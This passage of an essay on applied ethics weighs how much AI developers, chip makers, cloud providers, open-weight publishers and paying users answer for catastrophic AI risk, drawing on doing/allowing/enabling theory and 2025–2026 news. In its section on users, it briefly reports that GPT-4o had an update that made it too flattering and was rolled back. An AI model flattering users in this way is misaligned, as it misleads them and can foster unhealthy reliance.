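According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic's Amodei called that day for a "speed limit" on AI development. He announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. These delays are short, but they show that a company can slow down on its own without leaving the race.

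If Franz and Hans each offered to stop torturing prisoners on condition that the other stopped too, neither could go on using the other as an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite in that position, because neither can speak for developers in China, and without a reliable way to measure how capable a model is, each could suspect the other of cheating. The lack of such a measure is a good reason to work on developing one, but it doesn't justify ending negotiations.

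Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competition authorities are normally suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products. This gives companies a reason to be careful about private agreements, but much less reason to keep racing, because antitrust law is mainly concerned with agreements between competitors. It does not normally prevent a company from delaying its own model or asking lawmakers to restrict everyone's. A law that applied to all developers would also remove the fear that a less careful rival would take a cautious company's place.

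A company that says it cannot stop alone therefore has a special reason to support such laws. Samin accused Anthropic of lobbying against mandatory safety policies and of largely failing to support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic has also criticized a New York bill, saying that its definitions were unclear and that it would expose smaller companies to large fines. The bill's sponsor replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on final training runs. A developer may reasonably oppose a badly written law, but if it uses the race to justify its own work, it should propose a better law that would restrain both its rivals and itself.

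## Chip makers, cloud providers and open-weight releasers

Every company in the race, careful or not, buys chips or rents computing power from other firms. Some developers also publish their models, so that anyone can run and alter them. If a customer or a user of a published model causes a catastrophe, the supplier can say that it only enabled the harm. The strength of this excuse depends partly on what enabling means, and philosophers use the word in two ways. Someone can enable a harm by removing a barrier to it, like the person who pulls out the plug in Foot's flooded apartment, or by supplying the means, like a shopkeeper who sells a rifle to a murderer.

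### Removing a barrier

Suppose a doctor has put a patient on a respirator. Five more patients then arrive who will die without it, and she unplugs the first patient to save them. Now suppose someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has just set up, and an enemy takes the net away. Both the doctor and the enemy removed something that would have kept a person alive, but most people would say that the doctor lets her patient die and that the enemy kills his victim.

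Foot's theory counts both as allowing harm. Samuel Rickless defends this verdict. He thinks the enemy's malice misleads us, and that a passer-by who moved the same net to catch five other people would merely allow the one to die. A hangman who opens a trapdoor also removes a barrier, but he kills the prisoner. Rickless answers that nothing threatened the prisoner until the trapdoor opened, so the hangman started a new harmful sequence.

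McMahan thinks that removing a barrier to harm sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as merely allowing it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out his test, under which people who remove a barrier merely allow the harm if they provided the barrier and it either needs their continuing help or has not yet begun to work. The doctor provided the respirator and has to keep it running, so she allows a death. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm. Suppose a man's accountant misunderstands him and is about to send a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village. The man may phone to stop the payment, and if he does, he merely allows the deaths. A hangman who owns the gallows is a problem for the test, since it may imply that he merely allows the prisoner to die.

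McMahan's test gives plausible results for AI safeguards. A person who downloads a published model and strips out its safeguards removes a barrier that somebody else provided, like the enemy with the net. A cloud company that stops scanning for malicious customers withdraws a protection of its own, like the doctor. But unlike the doctor, who did not make her patient ill, the cloud company also supplies the machines that the malicious customers use.

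Other philosophers put these cases in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and thinks it is no worse than allowing harm unless the victims needed something that did not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and thinks its moral status depends largely on who had a right to the resource. Both categories fit respirators and nets better than chips, because a chip maker takes nothing from the people its customers endanger.

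### Supplying the means

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland developed a theory that also covers suppliers. Woollard (2019) explains it in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* with the example of a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill, she does harm, because she has acted and a complete causal process runs from her push to his injury. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, she merely allows the harm, because neither condition is met. If she takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart, she does what Barry and Øverland call enabling harm, because she has acted but no complete causal process connects her to Bill's injury.

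*Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019) counts enabling as a way of contributing to harm. Its example is a rich country that sells weapons to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorize its people. Barry considers knowingly giving others the means to do harm a particularly bad way of contributing to it.

According to Barry and Øverland, people must be willing to give up the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and the least to avoid merely allowing it. For example, if a person were morally required to spend $10,000 to save a stranger, they might be required to spend $100,000 to avoid enabling the stranger's death, and far more to avoid causing it. These sums are invented, and the theory does not supply real ones. Enablers must give up more than bystanders because the victim would normally have been better off if the enabler had never been there, while a bystander's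 absence would have changed nothing. Doers must give up more than enablers because they have more control over whether anyone suffers.

Woollard doubts that physical processes can mark the limits of enabling. A bank transfer or a new law can be part of an unbroken sequence leading to harm, even though energy and momentum have little to do with it. The same is true of publishing model weights, so the cart example is a poor guide to whether a release does harm or enables it. Woollard also thinks that ownership matters. Suppose Bob drives away a car that is about to stop a boulder from hitting Victor. On her view, Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but allows harm if it is his own. Barry replies that Bob enables harm in both cases, though taking Victor's car is much worse. This dispute does little to help suppliers, because owning a car gives Bob a reason to keep it for himself, but owning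 a rifle doesn't give anyone a reason to hand it to a murderer.

### What people say about enabling

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether other people draw the same distinction. They ran three online studies, each with 240 participants in the United States, and showed each participant one of eight short stories in which a cart injures a man, Tom. Another man, John, pushed the cart, failed to block it, removed a rock that would have stopped it, or put down a rock that kept Tom from escaping. John knew what would happen and could easily have avoided it in half of the stories, and could not have known in the rest.

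In the first study, participants had only two answers to choose from, and they disagreed about the cases in which John removed a rock. When he did so knowingly, 37% said that he allowed harm, compared with 17% when he knowingly pushed the cart and 90% when he knowingly failed to block it. The second study added "enabling" as an answer. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

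| What John did | Did he know? | Doing | Allowing | Enabling | Should compensate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | Yes | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Pushed the cart | No | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Failed to block it | Yes | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Failed to block it | No | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Blocked Tom's escape | Yes | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Blocked Tom's escape | No | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.6 |
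| Removed the rock | Yes | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.9 |
| Removed the rock | No | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.5 |

"Enabling" was the most common answer in all four rock stories, though by only one response when John knowingly removed the rock. The compensation ratings are more useful for judging suppliers. Participants thought John owed about as much for enabling the injury as for pushing the cart if he knew about the danger, but no more than for failing to help if he didn't.

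More than half of the participants also said "enabling" when John unknowingly pushed the cart, which Barry and Øverland would call doing harm. Some people may have used "enabling" to mean that John was not to blame. All eight stories involved barriers or carts rather than the sale of a weapon. But if people judge suppliers in the same way, a company that knows what a customer intends cannot expect much sympathy for having only enabled it.

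### When someone else makes the final choice

Unlike John, a supplier can point to another person who decided to do the harm. Under English and American law, a free and informed decision of this kind normally relieves whoever acted earlier of criminal responsibility. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, leaves open whether the decision makes the earlier person's conduct any less bad, but argues that this person can still owe the victims something. In one of his cases, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal damages property with it. If the vandal escapes, the owners may demand compensation from the worker. In another case, an assassin buys a rifle from the only available seller, who suspects what it is for. The seller shares responsibility for the killing.

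Bazargan-Forward adds that the vandal also wrongs the worker, by using the worker's mistake for an end he never wanted and making him accountable for the result. Other things being equal, the vandal commits two wrongs and the worker one. This is a reason to blame a terrorist more than the company that supplied him, but not a reason to blame the company less.

A supplier usually imposes less risk than an attacker does, because the customer may choose not to attack. If a sale raises the chance of an attack by ten percentage points, and half of such attacks succeed, the seller adds a 5% risk of harm, while an attacker who goes ahead adds 50%. But when a company sells to thousands of customers, it may be almost certain that at least one of them will attack somebody.

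Bazargan-Forward's rifle seller has no competitors, but most suppliers would say the buyer could have bought elsewhere. Barry thinks this weakens the duty without removing it. In his example, ten people pour waste into a river and poison Sally, though the waste from any five would have killed her. Susan, one of the ten, may add her waste to save two other people if she knows that enough of the others will go ahead anyway, but not if Sally would survive without her waste. Even if Sally would die anyway, Susan has a stronger duty than someone with no part in the poisoning.

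The claim that a sale makes no difference is also often false. According to *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), arms sales to oppressive regimes often leave the victims worse off than they would otherwise have been. For instance, an additional seller can lower prices, so that the regime buys more weapons.

### Chips

A chip maker can know what its largest customers are doing without inside information, because frontier developers announce their plans and publish warnings about their own products. It is harder to know who will use chips that a customer rents out. The American chip designer Nvidia had this problem with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore with close ties to China. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.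 US authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. But Bloomberg found that the chips kept arriving, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Ganguly's *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (2026) uses corporate records to trace a network of companies linking Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment, which suggests that a determined seller could have found the link too.

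The Megaspeed case shows what a chip maker can find out about a customer and how little it controls after delivery. Renting chips to a Chinese company is not a catastrophe, and a developer is not reckless because it is Chinese. By June 2025 Nvidia had enough doubts about Megaspeed to stop selling to it, but Megaspeed still obtained Nvidia chips afterwards. If those chips came through other sellers, a chip maker that wants to cut off a dangerous customer also has to check its distributors. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found a similar gap between a ban and its enforcement.

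US officials already expect chip sellers to look beyond the direct buyer. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters must describe how the recipient checks its own customers, and must list remote users in China and certain other countries. A chip maker could ask similar questions about safety. For example, it could sell large clusters only to developers that let outsiders test their models, while still selling smaller numbers of chips to hospitals and universities without that condition.

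On Barry and Øverland's ranking, a chip maker should give up substantial revenue rather than supply a developer that it has good reason to think reckless. Its loss need not be as great as the one the developer must accept, but it should be greater than anyone could demand of the dentist, who supplies nothing to developers.

### Cloud computing

A cloud provider keeps the machines it rents out and can turn them off. In another of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a woman lends her car to a friend who she knows will use it for an illegal race, and the friend hits a pedestrian. Once the race has started, she can do nothing to stop it, but a cloud provider is more like a lender who can turn off the engine remotely. If the provider learns that a customer has lost control of a model and leaves the machines running, it helps keep the harmful sequence going, which Foot counted as doing harm.

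Stopping is also relatively easy to justify. The provider would be withdrawing its own machines, which it must keep powering and maintaining, so on McMahan's test it would merely allow any loss to the customer. A contract might entitle the customer to notice or a refund, but it would hardly entitle them to keep endangering other people.

A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is enough to tell a frontier training run from an online shop. Customers have good reasons to keep their data private, and a provider that read all of it would create new dangers. But the provider could ask customers above a certain scale for evidence of safeguards without reading their files.

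The US government has imposed a duty of this kind for a different purpose. In May 2026, officials confirmed that chip exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a license (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers abroad. A new rule, in force since November 19, is meant to keep them from getting around export controls by doing so (BIS, 2026).

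Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that already provided this much had 90 days to get a license. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a seller's obligations do not end with an honest answer on the day of sale. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it when a company has deliberately avoided finding out.

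That definition would also suit a moral duty, because it keeps suppliers from profiting by not asking. The threshold addresses the splitting problem by counting linked data centers as one. A customer could still rent from several unconnected ones, but training a single large model that way would be hard.

However, the rule is poorly targeted as a protection against catastrophe, because it restricts customers by country rather than by how careful they are. It requires no license for an American developer, even a careless one, and may keep a careful Chinese developer from renting enough chips. A provider that complies with the rule may therefore still fail in its duty to the people its customers might endanger.

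The rule's effects may show whether American suppliers are replaceable. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Moonshot cannot rent equally good chips elsewhere, and its suppliers are closer to Bazargan-Forward's only rifle seller than to Susan at the river.

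### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who is using the model, and it can't repair or switch off copies that others have made. Because it both trained and supplied the model, it is linked to what the model does and to what users do with it. Anthropic could stop the cyberespionage group that misused its model in 2025 because the model ran on a service that Anthropic controlled. If the group had run a published model on its own computers, the developer would probably never have known.

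Bazargan-Forward imagines a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing the guns out of his car in a high-crime part of town. He does not want anyone to use them, but he has been so reckless that he cannot complain when a murderer's victims hold him responsible. Open release is similar in that the developer can be confident that some of the people who get the model will have bad intentions. But developers have several good reasons to publish weights, whereas the man has no good reason to get rid of his guns that way.

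One argument for releasing weights is that outside researchers can inspect a published model and test it for hidden flaws without the developer's permission, which matters if developers have a financial interest in finding their own models safe. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and a small firm in a poor country can adapt one without paying a monthly fee. The strongest argument is that if a few companies and governments controlled all the most powerful models, they might gain power over everyone else that nobody could check. On this view, keeping weights secret carries a catastrophic risk of its own.

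Critics can answer that developers could give vetted researchers access to the weights without publishing them, and that the weights of a very large model are not much use to someone without the chips to run it. A similar question arises when states arm foreign rebels to protect civilians. *Liability for Wrongful Assistance* (2022) argues that such help can be unjustified if it enables the rebels to harm innocent people, and considers cases in which the state could have prevented at least as much harm by using its resources differently. A developer that wants to help hospitals should likewise ask whether a smaller or less dangerous model would do. That substitute works less well when the case for release rests on the argument about power, because a weak open model does little to balance a strong secret one.

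As a compromise, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing the material has an advantage over training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which users with the weights can often undo cheaply. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker has to find the material and either teach it to the model or supply it with each request.

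But the previous model had scored only 33%. Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the filtering reduced that gain by less than ten points. Moonshot therefore made the new model somewhat less dangerous but still published one much better at hacking than its last. The company released the model on October 23, 2026, and could still have withheld the weights until they became public on November 4.

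A test score doesn't measure how many people a model will harm, and the same skill helps defenders find flaws in their own software. How much risk the release adds also depends on what attackers could already get, since downloading K3.1 Pro gives them nothing new if an equally capable open model is available. That was a weak excuse for this release, because K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of ability on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The index did not measure hacking alone, however.

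Moonshot could reply that someone else would soon have published an equally good model. If so, the release mainly gave attackers unsupervised use of such a model sooner. Even a few months can matter, since defenders need time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. A short delay is therefore worth more from the first developer to publish at a new level of ability than from those who follow, and the first developer has a heavier duty.

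A chip maker can refuse the next order and a cloud provider can cut off a customer, but an open-weight developer has to meet nearly all of its duty before publication. Attackers can retrain a published model, so testing it as it stands is not enough. The developer should first try to restore any capabilities it has removed, using the methods and money a capable attacker would have, and should keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous to publish.

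## Users and customers of frontier AI

The dentist who spent $5,000 on a kitchen may also pay $20 a month for a chatbot. If so, the dentist helps to fund the next frontier model and can no longer claim to be uninvolved. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen does harm directly, and we can condemn that without a theory of consumer responsibility. The ordinary subscriber is a harder case, because they want only recipes and help with letters but pay a company that may be endangering everyone.

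### What a subscriber contributes

The most obvious way users contribute to frontier AI is by paying for it, though most people don't. Only about 2.9% of American consumers paid for a major generative AI service in April 2026, according to Harvard research described in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026). Subscriptions also show investors that people want the product. The marketing professor Scott Galloway argued, according to the website Attack of the Fanboy, that a drop in OpenAI's subscriber numbers could affect the stock market more widely. Even people who pay nothing may supply data. The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) urged them to delete the app because "your conversations still feed the machine".

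Each of these contributions supplies a means, so the subscriber at most enables harm, which Barry and Øverland rank between doing harm and allowing it. The contribution is also very small. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, roughly one part in 200 million of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026).

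Even such a small share matters because the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a year of the company's work adds a 1% risk of killing everyone, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. One 200-millionth of that is 0.4 of a death, which is a lot to be responsible for in exchange for some recipes.

However, the risk would not fall in proportion to revenue. If OpenAI lost customers, investors might make up the difference, and many customers would pay a rival instead. If a subscription's real effect were a hundredth of its proportional share, 250 yearly subscriptions would add one expected death. If everyone who left went to an equally dangerous company, leaving would save nobody. So the subscriber's best excuse is that the money would be replaced or would go to another developer, not that the share is small.

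### Small chances of a large effect

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem through the example of buying chickens. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (Polkamp 2019) sets out Kagan's (2011) argument about a shop that orders 25 more chickens for every 25 it sells. Most purchases make no difference, but if exactly 25, 50 or 75 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them could have prevented the last order by not buying one. A buyer who has no idea how many others there will be has about a one in 25 chance of causing an order of 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds about one chicken to the shop's orders.

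An AI company might similarly order another batch of chips for every million subscriptions. Each subscriber would then have a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a very large order. Parfit (1981) saw no reason to ignore such small chances. He discussed an estimate that one vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Because the result affects more than 100 million people, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate can still outweigh the trouble of going to the polls.

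In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects to this use of averages. Supply chains contain buffers, such as spare stock, that absorb small changes in demand. Someone who knows about them may be confident of being far from the next threshold, which would make their chance of affecting production much lower than one would infer from the average. Norcross, another defender of the calculation, denies that such complications undermine it. If large changes in demand affect production, some small changes must too, and a buyer usually has no reason to think that theirs is less likely to do so than anyone else's.

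AI has buffers too, because companies plan data centers years ahead and investors can cover a bad month. Lisa reports that the four largest providers keep only 20% to 45% of their subscribers from one year to the next, so one more cancellation will hardly stand out. This turnover makes a threshold harder to locate, but it does not show that a subscriber is far from one. Budolfson's objection is stronger if investment barely responds to consumers. The AI Now Institute, a research group, relays a complaint that AI firms are pushing their products everywhere whether or not customers want them.

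The philosopher Richard Chappell has a good reply in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). If one person cannot get past the buffers, we should ask how many people could. If a feasible number could, each person has some chance of helping the group do so. If no feasible number could, a group boycott has little point either. A subscriber who says that cancelling is useless should therefore be equally doubtful about campaigns to cancel, and look for another way to reduce the danger.

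Julia Nefsky tries to avoid these calculations. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if it makes no difference to whether the result occurs. The act helps if, when the person acts, the result might still fail to come about partly because too few people act in that way. Someone who adds a cup of water to a tank for thirsty people is helping if there may not be enough cups, even though no single cup makes anyone noticeably less thirsty.

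On Nefsky's test, cancelling a subscription helps to slow a dangerous company if the company might otherwise carry on partly because too few people cancelled. This explains why joining a boycott can make sense, but it gives subscribers only a reason to help, like the one the dentist already had to donate. To show that subscribers breach a negative duty, one has to apply the test to paying instead, and argue that paying helps to bring about a catastrophe that a shortage of customers might have prevented. That may be true if the company depends on subscriptions, but it is false if the company would train the same model without them. In either case, the test does not determine how much a subscriber must give up.

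### Joining in a harm that would happen anyway

Barry and Øverland give a more direct argument for a negative duty. Polkamp describes one of their cases, which resembles Susan's at the river. Tom and fifty others shovel garden waste into a lake until it floods a small island and drowns Robinson, who lives there, though forty loads would have been enough to drown him.

Barry and Øverland answer that we should look at the death in more detail. If people tip their waste in one after another, the first forty drown Robinson and the other eleven contribute nothing. If everyone tips it in at once, part of each load probably helps to raise the water. Either way, Tom has a reason not to add his waste, because he may be among those who drown Robinson. The strength of that reason depends on how likely this is and how bad the result would be.

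Subscribers are more like people who all tip their waste into the lake at once, because the company pools their payments before it buys chips. If the resulting model causes a catastrophe, everyone who paid beforehand probably contributed to it. Someone who subscribes only after the company has trained the model is more like the forty-first person at the lake, though their money may go towards the next model.

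Polkamp doubts that belonging to such a group matters enough. If 67 people buy chickens and the shop orders only 50 more, the last 17 buyers can know that they played no part in the killing, yet they still seem to have a reason not to buy. She also worries that the benefits of an act will too easily outweigh a small chance of contributing to harm. Her third objection is that, with very large groups, it is unclear why making a tiny difference would be wrong. When Mary drives a gas-guzzling car through the desert for fun, her emissions might at most make countless people very slightly thirstier.

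The third objection is less damaging in the case of AI. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell discusses Nefsky's contrast between a very small chance of changing something important and a chance of making only a tiny difference. Mary's drive is an example of the second. But an AI catastrophe that kills people either happens or does not, so a subscriber who affects the risk at all has a very small chance of contributing to something terrible.

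The second objection is more serious, since chatbots are useful. Barry replies in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* with a new version of his river case, in which a great many people dump waste because the town dump is slightly less convenient. Each load does very little harm, but Susan should still use the town dump, and she owes Sally compensation if she doesn't. Barry asks how a group could owe compensation if none of its members had done anything wrong. If eight people out of ten vote to hire a hitman, each of the eight is responsible for the attack, even though the motion would have passed with fewer votes.

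The comparison with the hitman is too harsh on subscribers, who are not voting for anyone to get hurt. Susan's case is closer, but she knows that the waste will poison Sally. A subscriber at most adds to a risk, and only if the company could not get the money elsewhere. The subscriber's duty is therefore weaker than Susan's, but mild inconvenience is still no excuse for rejecting a safer choice.

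Most users would lose little by making that choice. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that in March 2026 the median American user would have given up chatbots for a month in exchange for $11.40. The mean was $124.50, so some people would lose far more than others. Giving up only one provider is easier still because, according to Lisa, customers increasingly regard ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes.

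### Large buyers and unwilling users

A company or university that buys AI for thousands of people has a heavier duty than any one of those people. One campaigner collected 500 signatures asking the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year, the price of 4,000 individual subscriptions. Losing a customer of that size is more likely to affect a developer's plans than losing one subscriber. An institution can also pay experts to read safety reports, so it has less excuse for ignorance. And it can negotiate. Before it renews its contract, it could insist that outsiders test the model, whereas an individual can only accept the terms or leave.

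Governments have the most bargaining power, but they may use it to weaken safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic sought a contract that would keep the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The Trump administration labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", and within hours OpenAI agreed to its own deal, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton School, complained that AI companies had let the administration play them off against one another. A government that cared about catastrophic risk could use the same tactic to reward the developer with the strictest safeguards.

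Many people do not choose the AI they use. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that 79% of ChatGPT's paying users pay for it themselves, but only 28% of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot are personal. Employers or schools provide the rest. Action Network's campaign page *No AI money in politics* criticizes bosses for demanding that staff fit AI into their work.

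Barry thinks it is unclear whether Susan may dump her waste even if she must do so to keep her job, and that she would still owe Sally compensation. But an employee who is ordered to use a chatbot may keep the job, because the employee is not helping to poison anyone in particular and the employer decides what to buy. The employer is mainly responsible, though senior staff who choose the software share the responsibility.

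Some people use frontier models to reduce risk, for example by looking for flaws in hospital software before criminals find them. They have a good reason to pay for the most capable model, because a weaker one might miss a flaw. That reason applies only to work that needs a frontier model, so a safety researcher who also uses one to plan holidays is, for that use, like any other customer.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

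In early 2026, activists started a boycott called QuitGPT after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund supporting Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported about 17,000 sign-ups and no public response from OpenAI. The Pentagon deal then made the campaign much bigger. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the nonprofit Psst.org, the organizers demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the tech industry's political funds, and that the company bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

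The effect was large for a day or two. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that American uninstalls rose 295% in a single day. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Worldwide use rose 3% on Monday. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

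The organizers estimated that they had caused more than 200,000 cancellations, a figure that Psst.org had not verified. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) gave a much higher number but cast doubt on whether even that would matter to OpenAI. At $240 a year each, 200,000 lost subscriptions would come to $48 million, about 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue in late November, and 700,000 would come to about 0.3%.

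OpenAI nevertheless made some concessions. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a memo that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The company renegotiated the contract to forbid the intentional use of its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. Legal experts questioned how enforceable this was, and one noted that the change did not address autonomous weapons. Customers were not solely responsible for the change, because many of OpenAI's own employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. But the episode suggests that a boycott can embarrass a company into changing its policy without costing it much money.

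QuitGPT was not a boycott over catastrophic risk, and its organizers said they were "not an anti-AI movement". Euronews (2026) reported that they recommended Gemini and Claude, among other alternatives. A customer who moved from ChatGPT to Claude may have been protesting surveillance, but they were still paying a company that builds frontier models.

Users can also press a company to keep a model it wants to retire. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts by people who wanted to keep the model, many of whom valued the relationship they had formed with it. OpenAI had earlier reversed an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it considered the model's successor less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. The dispute did not concern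 mass deaths, but a company that had to withdraw a dangerous model could face the same resistance, and users should not demand that it keep the model running.

### What users owe

If two services are about equally useful, a customer should choose the one whose developer is more careful, judging by outside tests and past conduct rather than advertisements. The customer gives up little by doing this, and companies gain a reason to compete on safety. This leaves open whether even the careful company should be in the race. Users can also send less money and attention to the frontier by using a smaller model for simple tasks, and by refusing to let companies train on their conversations where the service allows it. Lisa reports that switching between providers jumps when a major new model comes out. Customers who switch every time reward companies for releasing first, which is the behavior that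 worries people about the race.

Supporting regulation is probably the most useful thing an individual can do, because a law that binds every developer prevents the money from moving to a rival. QuitGPT's organizers have also turned to politics. In QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, they and more than 50 other groups ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund they accuse of trying to destroy AI regulation. Like cancelling a subscription, writing to a legislator has only a small chance of changing anything, but it doesn't require anyone to give up a useful tool.

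Users should switch providers if theirs hides serious incidents or refuses outside testing and a comparable service is available. They do not have to give up AI altogether just because they contribute to its revenue. Switching might take a household an afternoon of moving files. A bank that has built its customer service around one model would need longer, but it could tell the developer now which safety conditions it will require to renew its contract.

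## Consent and democratic authorization

A boxer who punches an opponent in the ring does not wrong him, as he would in the street, because the opponent has agreed to it. Quinn thought that the rule against harming people protects their say over their own bodies, and that say includes being able to permit what the rule would otherwise forbid. An AI company could therefore risk the lives of people who had agreed to the risk, even if it had no other strong justification.

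Agreement counts only if people know what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse, and they can agree only for themselves. The passengers in Häggström's taxi know roughly what jumping the drawbridge involves, and the driver will stay put if they say no. But they cannot give him permission to endanger a cyclist waiting on the other side. Similarly, engineers at AI companies may have decided that the risk is worth taking, but they cannot agree to it for everyone else, and the companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people at risk.

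### The veto dilemma

In medicine, informed consent gives every patient the right to refuse treatment. Häggström describes a dilemma, taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, about extending this right to large engineering projects. If everyone affected can refuse, any project that affects many people is in effect forbidden, and Häggström adds that technological progress would stop. If they cannot refuse, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

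The first half of the dilemma is worse than it sounds, because a large group is unlikely to agree unanimously even when each member is very likely to agree. If 10,000 people live under the flight path of a planned airport, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to it, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 22,000.

We could limit the veto to risks that are both grave and avoidable, which would let the airport go ahead. A model with a 1% chance of killing everyone would still need the consent of all eight billion people. Some opponents of AI companies would welcome that result, but the same rule would let one person stop a project that made everyone safer. Suppose an asteroid had a 20% chance of hitting the Earth, and a mission to deflect it would cut the danger to 1%, all of it from the mission itself. It is hard to believe that one person would be entitled to forbid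 the launch.

Häggström thinks the closest comparison in the literature is with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for which Pak-Hang Wong has examined the problem of consent. If a country sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, a farmer who feared the monsoon would fail could not opt out by moving away. Geoengineering is easier to defend in one respect, because it responds to warming that already threatens the farmer. An AI company can make a similar defense only if its models protect people from danger that other developers create.

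### Consent by using the product

If asking everyone is impossible, people may still have consented without being asked. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person who merely travels on a country's roads has tacitly consented to obey its government. By similar reasoning, the dentist who pays for a chatbot has accepted the AI industry's risks.

David Hume replied to arguments like Locke's by imagining a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The dentist has even less of a way out, because cancelling the subscription would leave the dentist facing almost the same risk of catastrophe. Continuing to pay therefore does not show that the dentist accepts that risk.

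Users also agree to much less than the company needs them to. They accept terms for using one product, not the risk of dying because of a later model. Even if two billion people used frontier models and had accepted that risk, they could not have accepted it for the other six billion.

### Consent that people would give

Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient whose life is in danger, on the assumption that the patient would agree. A developer could similarly argue that its gamble is good for each person, so everyone would accept it if they thought clearly.

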